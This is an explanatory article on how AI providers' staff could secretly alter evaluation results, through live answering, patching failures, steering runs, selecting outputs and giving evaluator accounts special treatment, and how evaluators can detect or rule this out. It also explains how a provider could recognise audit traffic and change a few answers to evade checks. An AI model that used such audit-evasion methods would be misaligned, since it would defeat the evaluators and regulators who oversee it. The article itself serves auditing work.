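# Hidden human intervention in evaluations of deployed AI models, and how it could be detected or ruled out

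## What is hidden human intervention, and why does it matter to a test?

Hidden human intervention in an AI evaluation is an undisclosed act by a person on the provider's side that changes what the evaluator receives or what counts as the model's result. The provider is the company that runs the model and returns its answers, and the evaluator is the person or organization that tests the model and reports how it did. Most of the leading models run only on machines their companies control, so outside evaluators usually have to send questions over the internet and cannot inspect what happens before the answers come back. Normally a computer does all of that work, but a person could intervene, and someone outside the company might have no way to notice.

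Suppose an evaluator sends ten hard mathematics problems to a company's model in the morning and receives seven good proofs by evening. The evaluator knows what they sent, what came back and how long it took, but can't tell from this who wrote the proofs. The model may have produced all seven unaided, or a mathematician on the company's staff may have fixed a broken step in two of them. The finished text might look the same either way.

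A real test came very close to this. First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians try AI systems on problems that they or their colleagues have solved but not yet published. After its third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered seven of ten problems correctly, with a limit of 24 hours and "no human input". The organisers can vouch that there was no such input on their own side because, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), they ran the systems themselves and gave each a single attempt per question. They had to infer what happened on OpenAI's side. Any outside test has this limit, and it is no reason to suspect OpenAI.

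The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad knew less. After AI companies announced their results on the 2025 problems, the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that his organisation could not validate the methods, including "whether there was any human involvement", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. One participant in an online discussion of the results, *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, had read some of Google's solutions and thought them complete, but could not say whether they were the model's exact output or a tidied version, and guessed that they were exact output.

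Such doubts are easy to raise, and they are not evidence that anybody intervened. After First Proof's first round in February 2026, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* named undisclosed input from mathematicians as one possible explanation of the companies' results, along with unreleased models and better internal software.

### Where the border runs

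People put a great deal of work into every commercial model, and most of it has nothing to do with hidden intervention. They write example answers for training and rate the model's draft answers before release, so that training can favour the better ones. This work shapes the model for every customer, but the model still answers new questions without human help. As a rough rule, hidden intervention has occurred if the answer would have been different had nobody at the company seen the evaluator's questions or the model's attempts at them. Suppose a mathematician writes a hundred training proofs in March, and the evaluator first submits a problem in June. The model's answer to that problem counts as its own work. If she then finds the problem in the company's records and writes a training proof for it, and the evaluator asks again in July, she deserves part of the credit for the second answer.

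A harness is code that calls one or more models, passes work between them and assembles the final answer. Human ingenuity in its design can matter a lot. In the October round, a harness named ProofCouncil, which uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine problems at a cost of $1,888, while a direct test of GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. The two extra problems are a reason not to credit the score to any single model, but nobody had to intervene in an answer to get them. Using a harness becomes hidden human intervention when someone at the provider interrupts a run to suggest an approach and doesn't disclose it.

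An intervention that is openly disclosed falls outside the definition, even if it changes the score. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's statement that, in First Proof's first round, it ran its model "with limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. This is steering, in which a person gives the model hints, corrections or suggestions to retry during a run. It may well have helped, but a reader who knows about it can discount the result. The definition also depends on who intervenes. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) discloses that in the second round the organisers themselves tried to repair small formatting errors that kept the AI systems' files from compiling. These repairs fall outside the definition both because the people who made them worked for the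 evaluator and because they were disclosed.

How much hidden human intervention matters depends on the claim being tested. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn what AI systems can solve "without an expert in the loop", so even a one-line hint would spoil a result. A law firm choosing a contract-review service, by contrast, wants correct reviews. If the provider employs lawyers to check the software's output, their work is part of what the firm would buy, and the finding that the service reviews contracts well would stand even if the provider never mentioned them. But that finding would not support conclusions about the model alone, such as that the same software could handle a thousand times as many contracts at the same quality.

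### The path of a question

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, which lets a program send questions to a provider's model and receive answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, has described the stages between a written question and a score. The table below largely follows that description and adds the points where a person could intervene.

| Stage | Who controls it | Where a person could stand |
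|---|---|---|
| Question, instructions and settings | Evaluator | Only the evaluator's own staff have access |
| Harness | Evaluator, an outside team or the provider | Beside a running harness, suggesting next steps |
| Aggregator (optional), a service that forwards questions to many providers | A third company | In the middle, reading or changing what passes |
| Provider's API | Provider | At the entrance, diverting questions from a known account, or later at the stored records |
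| Model and the software that serves it | Provider | At the controls, swapping the version or adding instructions |
| Returned answer | Provider | At the exit, editing an answer or choosing among several |
| Reported result | Evaluator or provider | Wherever someone decides which run counts |

Requests to an API normally carry a key that identifies the paying account. In First Proof's second round, the teams that submitted systems supplied any keys needed, so a provider could in principle have singled out the accounts that sent the questions.

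An evaluator who tests a model through the provider's API sees only the questions sent and the answers returned, which makes this a black-box test. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast black-box access with white-box access, which lets a tester examine the model's internal values and retrain it. They also introduce outside-the-box access, meaning access to code, documents and other information about how a company built and runs the system. This third kind is the most relevant to human intervention, because even a complete view of a model's internals doesn't show what happens to an answer after the model produces it. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access hides which subsystems a product contains, so a tester cannot, for instance, study the model and an answer-screening filter separately. An employee who screened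 answers would be hidden in the same way.

An unexpected jump or dip in a score is also poor evidence that an employee intervened, because it can have many mechanical causes. When Epoch AI put the same questions to the same openly published models through different providers, the scores differed. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers. A setting for how hard the model should reason got lost between the aggregator OpenRouter and Amazon's service, so three levels of effort gave the same performance. On a programming benchmark, changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

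### What the provider keeps

Each time a program sends a test question to a model, the provider receives the full text and may keep a copy, whereas a student leaves an exam with only an imperfect memory of the questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, draws this contrast mainly because stored questions can end up in training data, which can happen without ill intent. The same records also make patching possible, in which people read the test questions and change the system before the evaluator asks them again.

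While choosing their first ten problems, the organisers of First Proof switched off the option that let companies train on their conversations. Abouzaid and colleagues note that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They read the terms for Google's Gemini as allowing conversations seen by human reviewers to be kept for up to three years. So staff or contractors may read some conversations as part of their normal work.

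Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store the questions sent to its model or the answers it returns. For the second round, contributors tried their candidate problems on several models through OpenRouter under such terms. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* gives an insider's account, in which about 20 questions went to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The protection had a gap. Abouzaid and colleagues left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of these trials because it was not available with zero data retention, but it later became one of the four systems in the benchmark.

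Zero data retention makes patching much harder if the provider honors it, because nobody can study the questions afterwards. It does little to stop a person from watching questions as they arrive, because the provider's machines must hold the text while the model processes it. Evaluators outside the company also have to trust the provider, since they cannot observe the deletion.

### Higher scores and safer-looking ones

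In a contest or a test of ability, the provider gains from a high score. Truong and colleagues mention the attention and investment that can follow the top place on a leaderboard, and the penalty that a poor safety grade can bring. When an evaluator checks whether a model will help with a dangerous task, the provider may instead prefer a refusal or a clumsy, useless reply.

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 requests for harmful instructions and the model complies with 30. Someone at the provider finds those 30 in the records and adds a rule that blocks them. On a second run the model refuses all 200, but it still complies when the requests are slightly reworded. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the black-box tests can modify the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaws. Fixing the whole class of requests would be ordinary safety work. The provider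 is at fault here because it blocks only the tested requests and lets the evaluator believe the whole class is fixed.

Making a model look weaker or safer is also much easier than making it look stronger. To raise a mathematics score by hand, a company needs people who can do the mathematics in the time available, whereas almost anyone can spoil an answer in seconds. A test that is too hard for people to raise the score by hand can therefore still offer no protection against people lowering it.

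### Three standards of assurance

Reports that no person intervened rest on evidence of very different strength. The weakest evidence is that nobody has found a sign of intervention, and its value depends on who looked and whether their search would have found anything. Google's team said that its approach to the first round of First Proof problems involved "absolutely no human intervention", and Scientific American described this as the sort of claim that the next round's requirements would verify. The statement is some evidence, since a company that lied would risk exposure by its own staff, but it still relies on the provider's word. The organisers had asked participants for full transcripts without requiring them, and their later comparison of the two rounds lists the autonomy of the first round's systems as "Not verified".

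A stronger standard requires the test to make intervention impractical. A person could still have intervened, but only with more skill, speed or secrecy than is plausible. For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues rate autonomy as "Near-guaranteed". They ran every system on machines under their own control, with one attempt and at most 24 hours for all ten problems. The problems came from ten areas of mathematics. The people who had solved them reported that one took several days, another took four to five weeks, and a third took a serious effort by two mathematicians over four to five months. To supply such proofs by hand, a company would have needed specialists in every area on call, for problems it had not seen.

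The qualifier "near" is still needed. One referee said that an expert who knew the relevant papers well could have solved the several-days problem in a few hours, and a useful hint takes less time to produce than a proof. The organisers controlled the harnesses, but the calls to the models still went to the companies. The argument from difficulty also applies only where the provider wants a high score.

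The strongest standard is exclusion by the design of the test, which gives the provider's people no opportunity to intervene, however able or determined they are. An evaluator who downloads a model and runs it on an isolated computer meets this standard, because the model's maker never receives the questions. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected parts of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter, are meant to provide similar protection on a provider's own machines. One test can meet different standards for different kinds of intervention. For example, asking each question only once rules out patching between attempts but does not prevent a person from editing the answer before the evaluator receives it.

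In the October 2026 round, hidden intervention by the model's maker could be ruled out by design for one of the five entrants. That entrant, a harness called Humanize, ran on a self-hosted copy of Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published. This meant trusting whoever operated the copy instead of Moonshot. First Proof found major errors in every solution Humanize submitted. The systems that did well relied on models that outsiders can reach only through the companies that own them.

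## How could people behind the interface change a result?

Staff at the company that owns a model could change its test result by writing answers themselves, repairing the system between two rounds of questions, helping the model during a run, choosing which output counts, or giving a known evaluator better service than other customers get. These methods take very different amounts of work. Writing good answers on demand requires experts on duty when the questions arrive, whereas one person can pick the best of five finished answers in a few minutes.

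### Live answering

In live answering, a person writes or edits an answer before the evaluator receives it. That person has to see the question as it arrives, and the software has to hold back the model's answer until they finish. So at least two people would normally know, the engineer who sets this up and the expert who writes or edits the answers. A test that covers several fields would normally involve more experts.

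How much time people have to intervene depends on the system. If a chat model usually replies within ten seconds, nobody can read a hard question and answer it without an obvious delay. A research system that works on a problem for six hours leaves plenty of time. Editing the model's answer is also much quicker than writing a new one. A specialist might fix a sign error in a proof or delete a dangerous paragraph in a minute. The evaluator might notice a delay or a change of style, but the company would have better evidence in the software that diverts questions to people and the records of who opened which question.

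A small staff can change a result by rewriting a small share of the answers. Suppose a test has 2,000 equally weighted questions. Rewriting 100 answers can raise the score by at most 5 percentage points, and only if all 100 were wrong before and right afterwards. If the model gets 60% right and the staff choose answers at random, only about 40 of the 100 will need correcting, and the gain will be about 2 points. To gain more, the staff have to know, or guess well, where the model fails. At ten minutes an answer, rewriting 100 takes about 17 hours of work, which three people could finish in a day.

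Some results can be changed by altering far fewer answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies fairness audits, in which an auditor compares how often a system gives a favourable decision to members of two groups. With 200 cases from each group, changing one decision moves that group's rate by half a percentage point. A provider whose system exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point can therefore hide the excess by changing two of the 400 decisions. Correcting a long proof takes much more work, but a safety test with a pass mark can be almost as easy to manipulate as a fairness audit. If a model must refuse 99% of 400 harmful requests and it refuses 394, editing two replies turns a fail into a pass.

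Godinot and colleagues also calculate the chance of catching such edits. The auditor includes *k* control questions for which they already know the system's true output. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers, and *q* is the probability that the provider cannot tell a control from an ordinary question, the chance that at least one control is altered is 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*. With 20 controls that the provider cannot recognize (*q* = 1), the auditor has about a 64% chance of detecting 100 changes among 2,000 answers, but less than a 10% chance of detecting two among 400. A chatbot's wording varies from one run to the next, so an evaluator rarely knows its true output as exactly as this formula requires.

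### Patching

Patching allows more time, since staff may have days or weeks before the evaluator asks the questions again. One person with access to the provider's records can pick out the failures. Adding training examples, a filter or an extra instruction usually involves a few colleagues, but they need not all know the purpose. An engineer whose manager asks them to fix 30 bad answers may not know that the answers came from an evaluation. The change would leave an entry in the company's version history. An evaluator might also see the model do much better on the old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty.

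All this effort helps only if the questions are asked again, and on some tests they are. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking in which visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared word for word again in January 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company with models in the ranking, and they could study repetition because Cohere's API had received 197,217 single-question conversations from the site.

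They then trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena material. On 500 hard questions from the site, the version trained without Arena material had a win rate of 23.5% against a fixed opponent, while the version with 70% Arena material reached 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the benefit was specific to Arena-style questions. Arena objected in a published reply that an AI judge had decided these comparisons and that they do not represent its live ranking. The training also used a broad collection of questions, which is cruder than patching known failures. Still, the result suggests that a provider could gain a good deal from its records of past tests.

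When staff know who is examining their company, they can clean up what the examiner will see. Carrier Management (2025) carries a Reuters investigation, based on internal documents, that describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this in Japan. Regulators there were judging its efforts against scams by searching its public library of ads. Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms and celebrity names, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One memo recorded that they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement.

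Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this was not misleading, because the deleted ads also disappeared from the company's platforms. That is a fair point about those ads, but the searches were no longer a good guide to scams that nobody had searched for. The documents also describe keyword lists for other countries, which staff compiled "to mimic what regulators may search for".

### Steering

To steer a model, a person has to see its partial work and be able to add something to the run. When a system spends hours on one problem, a specialist may need only a few minutes to notice that it is stuck and suggest another method. If the provider runs the harness, one employee can do this alone by typing into it. OpenAI disclosed that it made suggestions of this kind to its model in the first round of First Proof.

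Steering the model is harder when the evaluator runs the harness and sends only the model calls to the provider. The provider's staff would then need special software to insert a hint into the model's working before the call timed out. A complete transcript would contain the hint unless somebody removed it. The final answer would be much weaker evidence of the intervention, because the model did write it.

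### Selection

A person behind the interface can improve a result without writing anything, by choosing among several of the model's answers. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability 0.3 on each independent attempt. Five attempts all fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so someone who recognises a correct answer will have one to send with probability of about 0.83. An evaluator who receives only the chosen answer would think the model almost three times as likely to solve the problem as it is on a single attempt.

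The real gain may be smaller. If the model fails for the same reason every time, for instance because it has misunderstood the question, five attempts are no better than one. The person also has to recognize a correct answer, which is harder for a twenty-page proof than for a number a computer can check. Spoiling a result is easier than improving it, since the same model gets at least one of five attempts wrong more than 99% of the time.

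A single employee can run the model five times in parallel and choose one of the answers in the time it takes to read them. The model wrote all of the chosen text, so its style doesn't reveal the selection. Only the provider's logs and computing bill would show that the model ran five times when the evaluator had asked for one run.

Software can also choose among answers, for example by running the model five times and having a second model pick the best one. That selection is part of the system under test, because it works the same way for every customer and on questions that no employee has seen. A person who selects answers supplies knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, which is part of the ability the evaluator wants to measure, and customers don't get that person with the product. Automatic selection is still worth reporting with the score, because five runs cost roughly five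 times as much as one.

#### Choosing among versions of a model

Companies can also select among whole models before a public ranking, and there is good evidence that they do. Singh and colleagues examined data from about 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main ranking shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Including Arena's separate ranking for image questions, Meta tested 43. A company could see the scores of its private variants and release whichever it preferred, without the other scores becoming public. The study contains no evidence that people wrote or edited any of the answers.

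Choosing the top-scoring variant inflates the score even when all the variants are equally good. Each score reflects a model's strength plus luck in the votes, and the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

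Arena replied that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The size of the benefit is more doubtful. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena said these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to zero as new visitors voted.

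Arena is probably right that the effect of luck fades, because new votes don't repeat it. But if Meta tries 27 versions and releases the one visitors like best, it keeps whatever part of the lead came from a real difference between the versions. Arena considers this a good use of its ranking because it helps companies find their best models.

The two sides, which both have a stake in the argument, also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published the rules in March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Arena's April 2026 statement of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says companies may still test several variants privately, but a model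 tested this way now has a preliminary score until enough people have voted after its release.

Meta's Llama 4 also raised the question of whether the ranked model was the one the public could use. Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account may be second-hand, because he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. Providers that want an Arena score before a model's public release must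 now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the planned release.

### Special treatment of an evaluator's account

People at a company can give an evaluator special treatment without reading any of the questions. An engineer could write a rule that recognises the evaluator's account and sends its traffic to a stronger version of the model, or lets the model reason for longer. The rule then runs automatically. The engineer may be the only person who knows about it, although colleagues could come across it in the configuration files. An outsider could detect it by sending the same questions from that account and another one and finding a consistent difference in service. A company might instead ask staff to watch the account and restart runs that crash, which takes more people but sounds like normal customer care.

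Artificial Analysis compares AI models and the services that run them. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbids providers to handle its requests with reserved machines, a different model from the one ordinary customers get, or a less compressed copy of that model. Providers also may not process its requests in unusually small batches, which would make each answer arrive faster. The methodology allows features that any customer can use. These rules are precautions, and the document contains no accusation that a provider has broken them.

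Artificial Analysis also checks whether providers give its account special treatment. It sends identical requests from its main account and from accounts set up as an ordinary developer would, and investigates if the results differ materially. Latent Space, which interviewed the founders, calls this a "mystery shopper policy" and reports that it covers tests of intelligence as well as speed. The method works well against a provider that identifies evaluators only by their accounts. If the provider recognises the questions themselves, both accounts will get the same special treatment and the comparison won't reveal it.

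### How a provider can recognise an evaluator

The provider often knows who is evaluating its model. Godinot and colleagues note that audits for regulators are typically declared or easy to detect. Anyone who tests a model before its release needs the provider's permission to use it. Free credits can also identify an evaluator. On the forum Hacker News, the user ofirpress wrote that benchmarks are costly to run and that leading model companies sometimes give free credits, usually once a benchmark is popular. Another user asked whether the companies then knew that requests made with the credited API key "should be treated with care". A third replied that they could, but that Anthropic deserved some trust.

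ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs its own AI benchmarks, accepts donations and credits from AI companies and states that these contributions do not influence what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. This commitment covers ARC Prize's own conduct, so a company could still recognise an account it gave credits to.

An evaluator who pays with an anonymous account can still leave clues. The clues Artificial Analysis lists are the account, the API key, the internet address, technical labels attached to each request, the contents of the request and the pattern of traffic. A small business using a chatbot is unlikely to send a sudden burst of 2,000 unrelated exam questions. When the questions are public, a provider can search its incoming traffic for them.

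Specially constructed test questions can be even more conspicuous. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot them and send them to the genuine model while other customers get a substitute. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it knows all the questions before it has to answer any, because it can then decide which few answers to change. When questions arrive one at a time, the provider has to make each decision without knowing what comes next. Evaluators can therefore make test questions harder to recognize by spreading new, ordinary-looking ones over several accounts and many days, although this costs more and takes longer.

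### Reasons to intervene and reasons not to

When many models have similar scores, a provider may want even a slightly better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an essay on private evaluators, notes that companies have publicly boasted of leads of 5 to 20 points on Arena's ranking. A company can also intervene to avoid an expense. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify all its advertisers, which its documents estimated would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Repeating some searches and deleting the results was far cheaper.

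An employee whose promotion depends on a launch might improve a result without a manager asking or knowing. Artificial Analysis seems to have thought of this, because it makes providers responsible for the conduct of every employee, contractor, adviser or affiliate who knows about its measurements.

The main deterrent is the risk that someone who knows about the intervention will reveal it. Suppose, for illustration, that each such person has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 10% with two people and about 40% with ten. A team of experts writing answers around the clock is therefore much riskier for a company than one engineer with a rule for a particular account. Documents can also leak. The material on Meta's ad searches came from staff in departments including finance, legal affairs, public policy and safety.

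Exposure can have serious consequences. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4 and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to remove an offending provider from all its rankings and to say publicly why. A company that wins customers with answers its model cannot produce will also disappoint them soon after they start paying. These risks discourage live answering most. Selection is easier to defend if discovered, because a company can say that it merely released its best model.

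An evaluator may have financial reasons not to investigate closely. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both companies were its customers, and proposes that evaluators publicly disclose such ties.

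## Has anyone been caught passing off human work as a machine's?

Several companies have used people to do work that customers or investors believed a machine was doing. All the well-documented cases concern products, and as of December 2026 nobody has publicly proved that a provider's staff secretly wrote answers while an outsider was testing a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The trick is much older than AI. The Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton", had a human player hidden in its cabinet. More recently, in 2026, people posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for software.

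### Nate: charged, not yet tried

Nate was a shopping app whose makers promised that AI would complete a purchase from any online shop after a single tap. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The office alleged in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" while Saniger was telling investors that AI did the work. Hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines allegedly filled in the orders by hand. Prosecutors alleged that he raised more than $40 million. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), sued Saniger at the same time, alleging that he raised over $42 million and also sold about $3 million of his own shares.

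An employee of one investment firm tried to check by asking how often a human had to step in, and in February 2020 Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The same employee also bought something through the app, and the purchase appeared to succeed, which suggested that the app worked as described. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that staff would complete those orders promptly. If so, this was live answering combined with special treatment of known accounts. A test purchase had little chance of revealing it, because the order would go through whether software or a person entered the details. Timing an order from an account that Nate didn't recognise might have worked better, since Saniger had told another investor that orders took 10 seconds on average.

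In June 2022, an article in The Information, a technology news site, cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. The later complaint drew on internal evidence, including a June 2021 message in which an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

By the SEC's dates, the alleged deception had lasted about three years when the article appeared, a surprisingly long time for a secret that depended on hundreds of workers. If 100 of them had each had an independent 5% chance per year of exposing it (the figure used earlier to illustrate the risk of leaks), the chance of it staying secret for three years would have been less than one in a million. It probably lasted because few people knew both how the orders were placed and what Saniger was telling investors. The contractors knew that they were placing orders, but they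 needn't have known what he was telling investors. He also allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, and told engineers not to discuss their progress on AI with other employees. A large hidden workforce is therefore less likely to expose a company than its size suggests.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025. The court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September 2026, with a status conference on November 5. The SEC's case moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain, and its first conference was set for June 2026. No verdict or settlement in either case was publicly known by early December, so the account above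 remains a set of allegations.

### Google Duplex: admitted

Google Duplex was a service that telephoned restaurants to book tables in a remarkably human voice. In May 2019, reporters working on the New York Times article *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) listened as it called a Thai restaurant in California. Asked whether he was a robot, the caller laughed and said no. Google confirmed that he was a person in a call centre. It said that people started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the machine started. By these figures, a person took part in roughly 36% of calls.

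The reporters concluded that humans still largely operated the service, because people had made three of their four successful bookings. But four bookings is a very small sample. If people took part in 36% of calls at random, they would be involved in three or more of four bookings about one time in seven. Two of the four bookings were also at the same restaurant, and Google said it might have used a person there because it lacked signs that the restaurant took reservations. The test showed that people were making some of the calls, but Google's own figures are a better guide to how many.

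Google had partly disclosed its use of human operators. In *Google Duplex*, the announcement of the service, Leviathan and Matias (2018) wrote that the system completed most tasks without human involvement and could pass difficult ones to a human operator. They also described operators who supervised calls in real time while the system was learning a new kind of task. A few weeks later, a Google executive told Popular Science, for *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*, that about four in five calls were fully automated. But Google did not mention human help in its first public demonstration, and someone who asked the app for a table had no obvious way to know whether a person or the AI would call. Anyone who judged the AI by its successful bookings would have overrated it.

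### Amazon and Builder.ai: disputed

In Amazon's checkout-free shops, customers pick up goods and leave, and cameras and sensors work out the bill. The Information reported in April 2024 that people had needed to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, and that more than 1,000 workers in India did this and related work. Amazon called the account inaccurate and said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system, and confirmed purchases only in the small minority of visits where the software was unsure. Both sides agree that people watched recordings but disagree about how many customers' bills depended on human review, and only Amazon has the records that could settle this.

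In 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported staff claims that human engineers did most of the work that Builder.ai, a London company then called Engineer.ai, credited to AI. The company sold AI-assisted app development and described its tools as "human-assisted". After it collapsed in May 2025, a story spread online that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. Former employees told The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, that this was false. They said the company had built real AI tools and also employed many developers to write customers' apps, as a development company would be expected to do. Its collapse followed the discovery that it had greatly overstated its revenue. The company may well have exaggerated its AI, but the evidence doesn't support the story that the AI was really 700 engineers.

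### Deep Blue: an accusation nobody could test

The best-known dispute over human help for a machine concerns IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. He won the first game of the rematch, but the second made him suspect that Deep Blue had human help.

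On its 36th move, Deep Blue could have advanced its queen and won two pawns. The Independent reported that grandmasters in the audience expected it to do so. Chess programs of the time tended to take pawns when they could, and strong players exploited this by offering them pawns in return for an attack. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved its bishop to e4, which shut down Kasparov's only real chance of counterplay. He resigned eight moves later. The next day his team told him that he could have forced a draw from the final position by giving check repeatedly.

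After game three, Kasparov said that only the world's top players could have found the bishop move, yet the machine had then overlooked what he called an easy draw. He could not reconcile the two, and suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine.

The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) gave a mechanical explanation of the move in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move, but it spent roughly 15 on this one. At first, a queen move that won material scored highest. The score fell as Deep Blue searched further ahead, because Kasparov would get too much in return, so it kept searching and found that the bishop move preserved its gains without that drawback. All of this was within the depth it could search, but the drawing sequence at the end of the game was slightly too long. Schaeffer and Plaat also pointed out that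 Kasparov had missed the draw too.

This explains both the brilliant move and the blunder. The theory of a hidden grandmaster explains only the brilliant move, since a grandmaster who was helping at move 37 might have been expected to keep helping. The long pause is consistent with both explanations, because a machine needs extra time to work through a hard position and a person would have needed time to intervene.

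Chung-Jen Tan, who led IBM's Deep Blue team, said the machine received no human assistance during the games. In a later technical paper, its developers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed its success to features that included specialised chips, a complex method of scoring positions and a strong emphasis on search extensions, which make a program look deeper along selected lines of play.

People changed Deep Blue's program between its games against Kasparov. IBM said the rules allowed this and its staff had used the time to fix bugs, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. The changes were not secret, but they meant Kasparov might face a slightly different version of the program in each game.

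#### The missing records

Kasparov asked for the computer's logs, above all those for game two, which would show what it had considered before each move. According to a news report from the end of the match, *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, IBM agreed on the eve of the last game to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party. The next evening IBM said it would not release them to Kasparov or the public, though parts might appear in scientific journals. Weeks later, Kasparov wrote in Time magazine that he still didn't have the complete printouts. He challenged IBM to ten more games, with an independent organiser and advance access to the logs of ten games Deep Blue had played against someone else. IBM declined a rematch and dismantled the machine.

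IBM eventually put the logs on its website, about three years after the dismantling according to a 2006 post in the *Computer Chess Club Archives*, but the argument continued. In the comments beneath Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), someone posting under the name Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, wrote that IBM had given him copies in 1997 and had thought publication unimportant. "Why should they have to prove a negative?" he asked. Another reader replied that IBM could have altered the logs before printing them.

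There is no evidence that IBM faked the logs, and inventing plausible calculations for a whole game would have been much more work than suggesting one bishop move. But IBM alone had the logs for years, so they could no longer convince a determined sceptic. Handing a full copy to an independent expert on the night of game two would have taken IBM little effort. Schaeffer and Plaat note that IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor who paid the match officials. They did not question the officials' honesty, but the arrangement left nobody with clear authority to demand the records.

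#### What later programs could show

Other chess programs offered an indirect test. The 2006 post reported that one program ran for two days and another for one day without choosing Deep Blue's 36th move, the pawn exchange, but that some programs of the day did find the bishop move. Silver reported that by 2015 three leading programs all chose the pawn exchange, and the analysis he printed from one of them took 2 minutes and 15 seconds. He also found that the queen move was less of a mistake than people had thought, if White followed it with the same bishop move.

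So the argument that no machine could have played this way was wrong. It was based on what other programs could do in 1997, and Deep Blue was far faster than they were. The later results don't prove that Deep Blue found the moves unaided, since a different program on different hardware only roughly approximates it. According to *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Kasparov said in a 2016 interview that, after much analysis of his own play and the computer's, he took back his conclusion that IBM had cheated.

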